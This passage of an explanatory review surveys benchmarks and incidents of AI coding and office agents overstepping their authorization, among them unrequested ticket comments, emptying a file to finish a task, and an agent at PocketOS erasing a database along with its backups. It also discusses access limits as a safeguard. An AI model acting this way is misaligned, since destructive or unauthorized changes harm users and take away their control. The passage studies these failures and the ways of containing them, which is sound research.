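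Seventy-six of these scenarios had two versions, which differed only in whether the request included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. The table gives the share of overeager runs for three language models in Claude Code.

| Model | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the limits clearly helped, but two of the models still exceeded them in 3 of the 76 scenarios. GLM-4.6 never exceeded them, though its results are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 4.8%. The benefit may also be smaller in other settings. When Qu and colleagues varied other aspects of the scenarios at the same time, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

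The software around the model mattered more than the model itself. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks on average, but its overeager rate excludes runs that timed out. The rates may be too high, because when a person checked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic test had counted as overeager were not, all of them in one type of scenario.

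### Changes that nobody authorized

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures unrequested changes in office work, using a default much like that of Zhang and colleagues. Each of its 201 tasks involves emails, calendars or support tickets, and comes with a set A of changes that the user has authorized. If W is the set of changes the agent makes, the unauthorized ones are

W \ A,

that is, everything in W that isn't in A. The benchmark makes a small exception for bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. As with an avoid set, an unauthorized change counts even if the agent reverses it later.

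Eleven language models attempted each task once. They reached the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 15.2%. They also made such changes in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, so reaching the goal doesn't mean that the agent left everything else alone. In one task, the user asked the agent to answer a client's complaint, and four of the models sent the reply but also added a comment to a related support ticket.

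Many people wouldn't mind the extra comment, but the benchmark measures whether the user authorized a change, not whether the change did harm. Three human annotators judged 106 possible changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. The lack of a clear majority on the other 28 suggests that even careful users may find it hard to say exactly what they have authorized.

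In the same experiment, developers had told every agent to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but the agents changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks. A separate test on 115 tasks gave three of the models a stronger instruction to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organization or changing anything the user hadn't named.

| Model | Unauthorized changes, before and after | Goals reached, before and after |
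|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3%, 5.2% | 95.7%, 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2%, 12.2% | 93.9%, 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3%, 7.0% | 97.4%, 84.3% |

The instruction behaved rather like a penalty of unknown size. It prevented many unauthorized changes and somewhat reduced performance on the task, but nobody could have calculated from its wording how many unauthorized changes would remain.

The problem persists in more capable models. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 ordinary coding tasks and used language models to reword the requests slightly until an agent completed the task but also did some harm. It then tested four stronger models on the best 150 of the resulting tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another without adding them twice if it runs again. An agent achieved this by emptying the first file. Zhang and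 colleagues' agent would have treated the contents of that file as an unknown feature and therefore off limits.

On average, the four models completed 95.1% of the tasks, and in 58.2% of all runs they completed the task but also did the harm the test checks for. That second rate was 56.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker models had already done harm, so these rates don't estimate how often the models do harm in everyday use. Human reviewers also checked 25 of the tasks and judged 4 invalid. Still, the results suggest that the stronger models share many of the weaker models' harmful behaviors. The tests check only the final state, so they miss any harm that an agent does and then reverses.

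### Limits set outside the agent

A defender of avoid sets can reply that they don't have to be enforced through verbal instructions. If the agent's account has no permission to change the production database, the command fails however the agent was trained. The access limit blocks the action itself, rather than only removing it from the agent's model, so it still works if the model is wrong.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their boundaries, uses limits of this kind. When the task is to write code, the agent may modify one target file and may not create, delete or modify any other. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, the target file is free and every other file is locked. *ContextCov* (2026) turns the written instructions that many software projects keep for agents into executable checks. A program can apply these checks to every change, while a person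 reading a long list of edits may overlook a violation.

These limits can restore a hard constraint on what the agent does directly, but someone still has to decide what to lock. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* needed a handwritten policy for each type of task. In the folder with five files, the agent needs permission to delete rubbish. A rule that lets it delete anything in the folder doesn't protect the passwords, and a rule for each file protects them only if someone notices that the old settings file matters. Access rules also can't resolve an ambiguous request. In one of the office tasks, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails from Alice have that subject. The agent may have permission to forward both, but only the user knows which one to send.

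Deriving the limits from written instructions avoids some of this work, but the checks can cover only what the instructions mention, and a program may misinterpret the instructions. An instruction such as "don't break anything the sales team needs" would be particularly hard to turn into a check, because it depends on what the sales team is doing.

An access limit restricts only the agent's own actions, while an avoid set forbids a state however it comes about. Suppose an agent may change only one file of a program, and it introduces an error there that deletes customer records when a colleague later runs the program. The records are lost even though the agent never had access to them. To prevent this, someone would have to test the program before it can reach the real records, or model what the change will do.

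Tighter limits make the agent less useful, just as a larger avoid set does. One of the tools in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, smolagents, blocks ordinary file operations by default, so the agent needed separate tools for reading, updating and deleting files before it could do the file tasks. Once an agent has a tool for deleting files, someone again has to decide which files it may delete.

Some mistakes will get through, so whether people can reverse them also matters. At PocketOS, the agent erased the backups along with the database because both were on the same volume. A backup that the agent had no permission to change would have let the company recover most of its data, though it would not have kept the agent out of the forbidden state.

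For a household robot, the closest equivalent to restricting a user account is a physical barrier, such as a locked study door or a cabinet for the vase. A barrier doesn't help if the robot has to carry the vase to another room, because whether the vase breaks then depends on the robot's grip.
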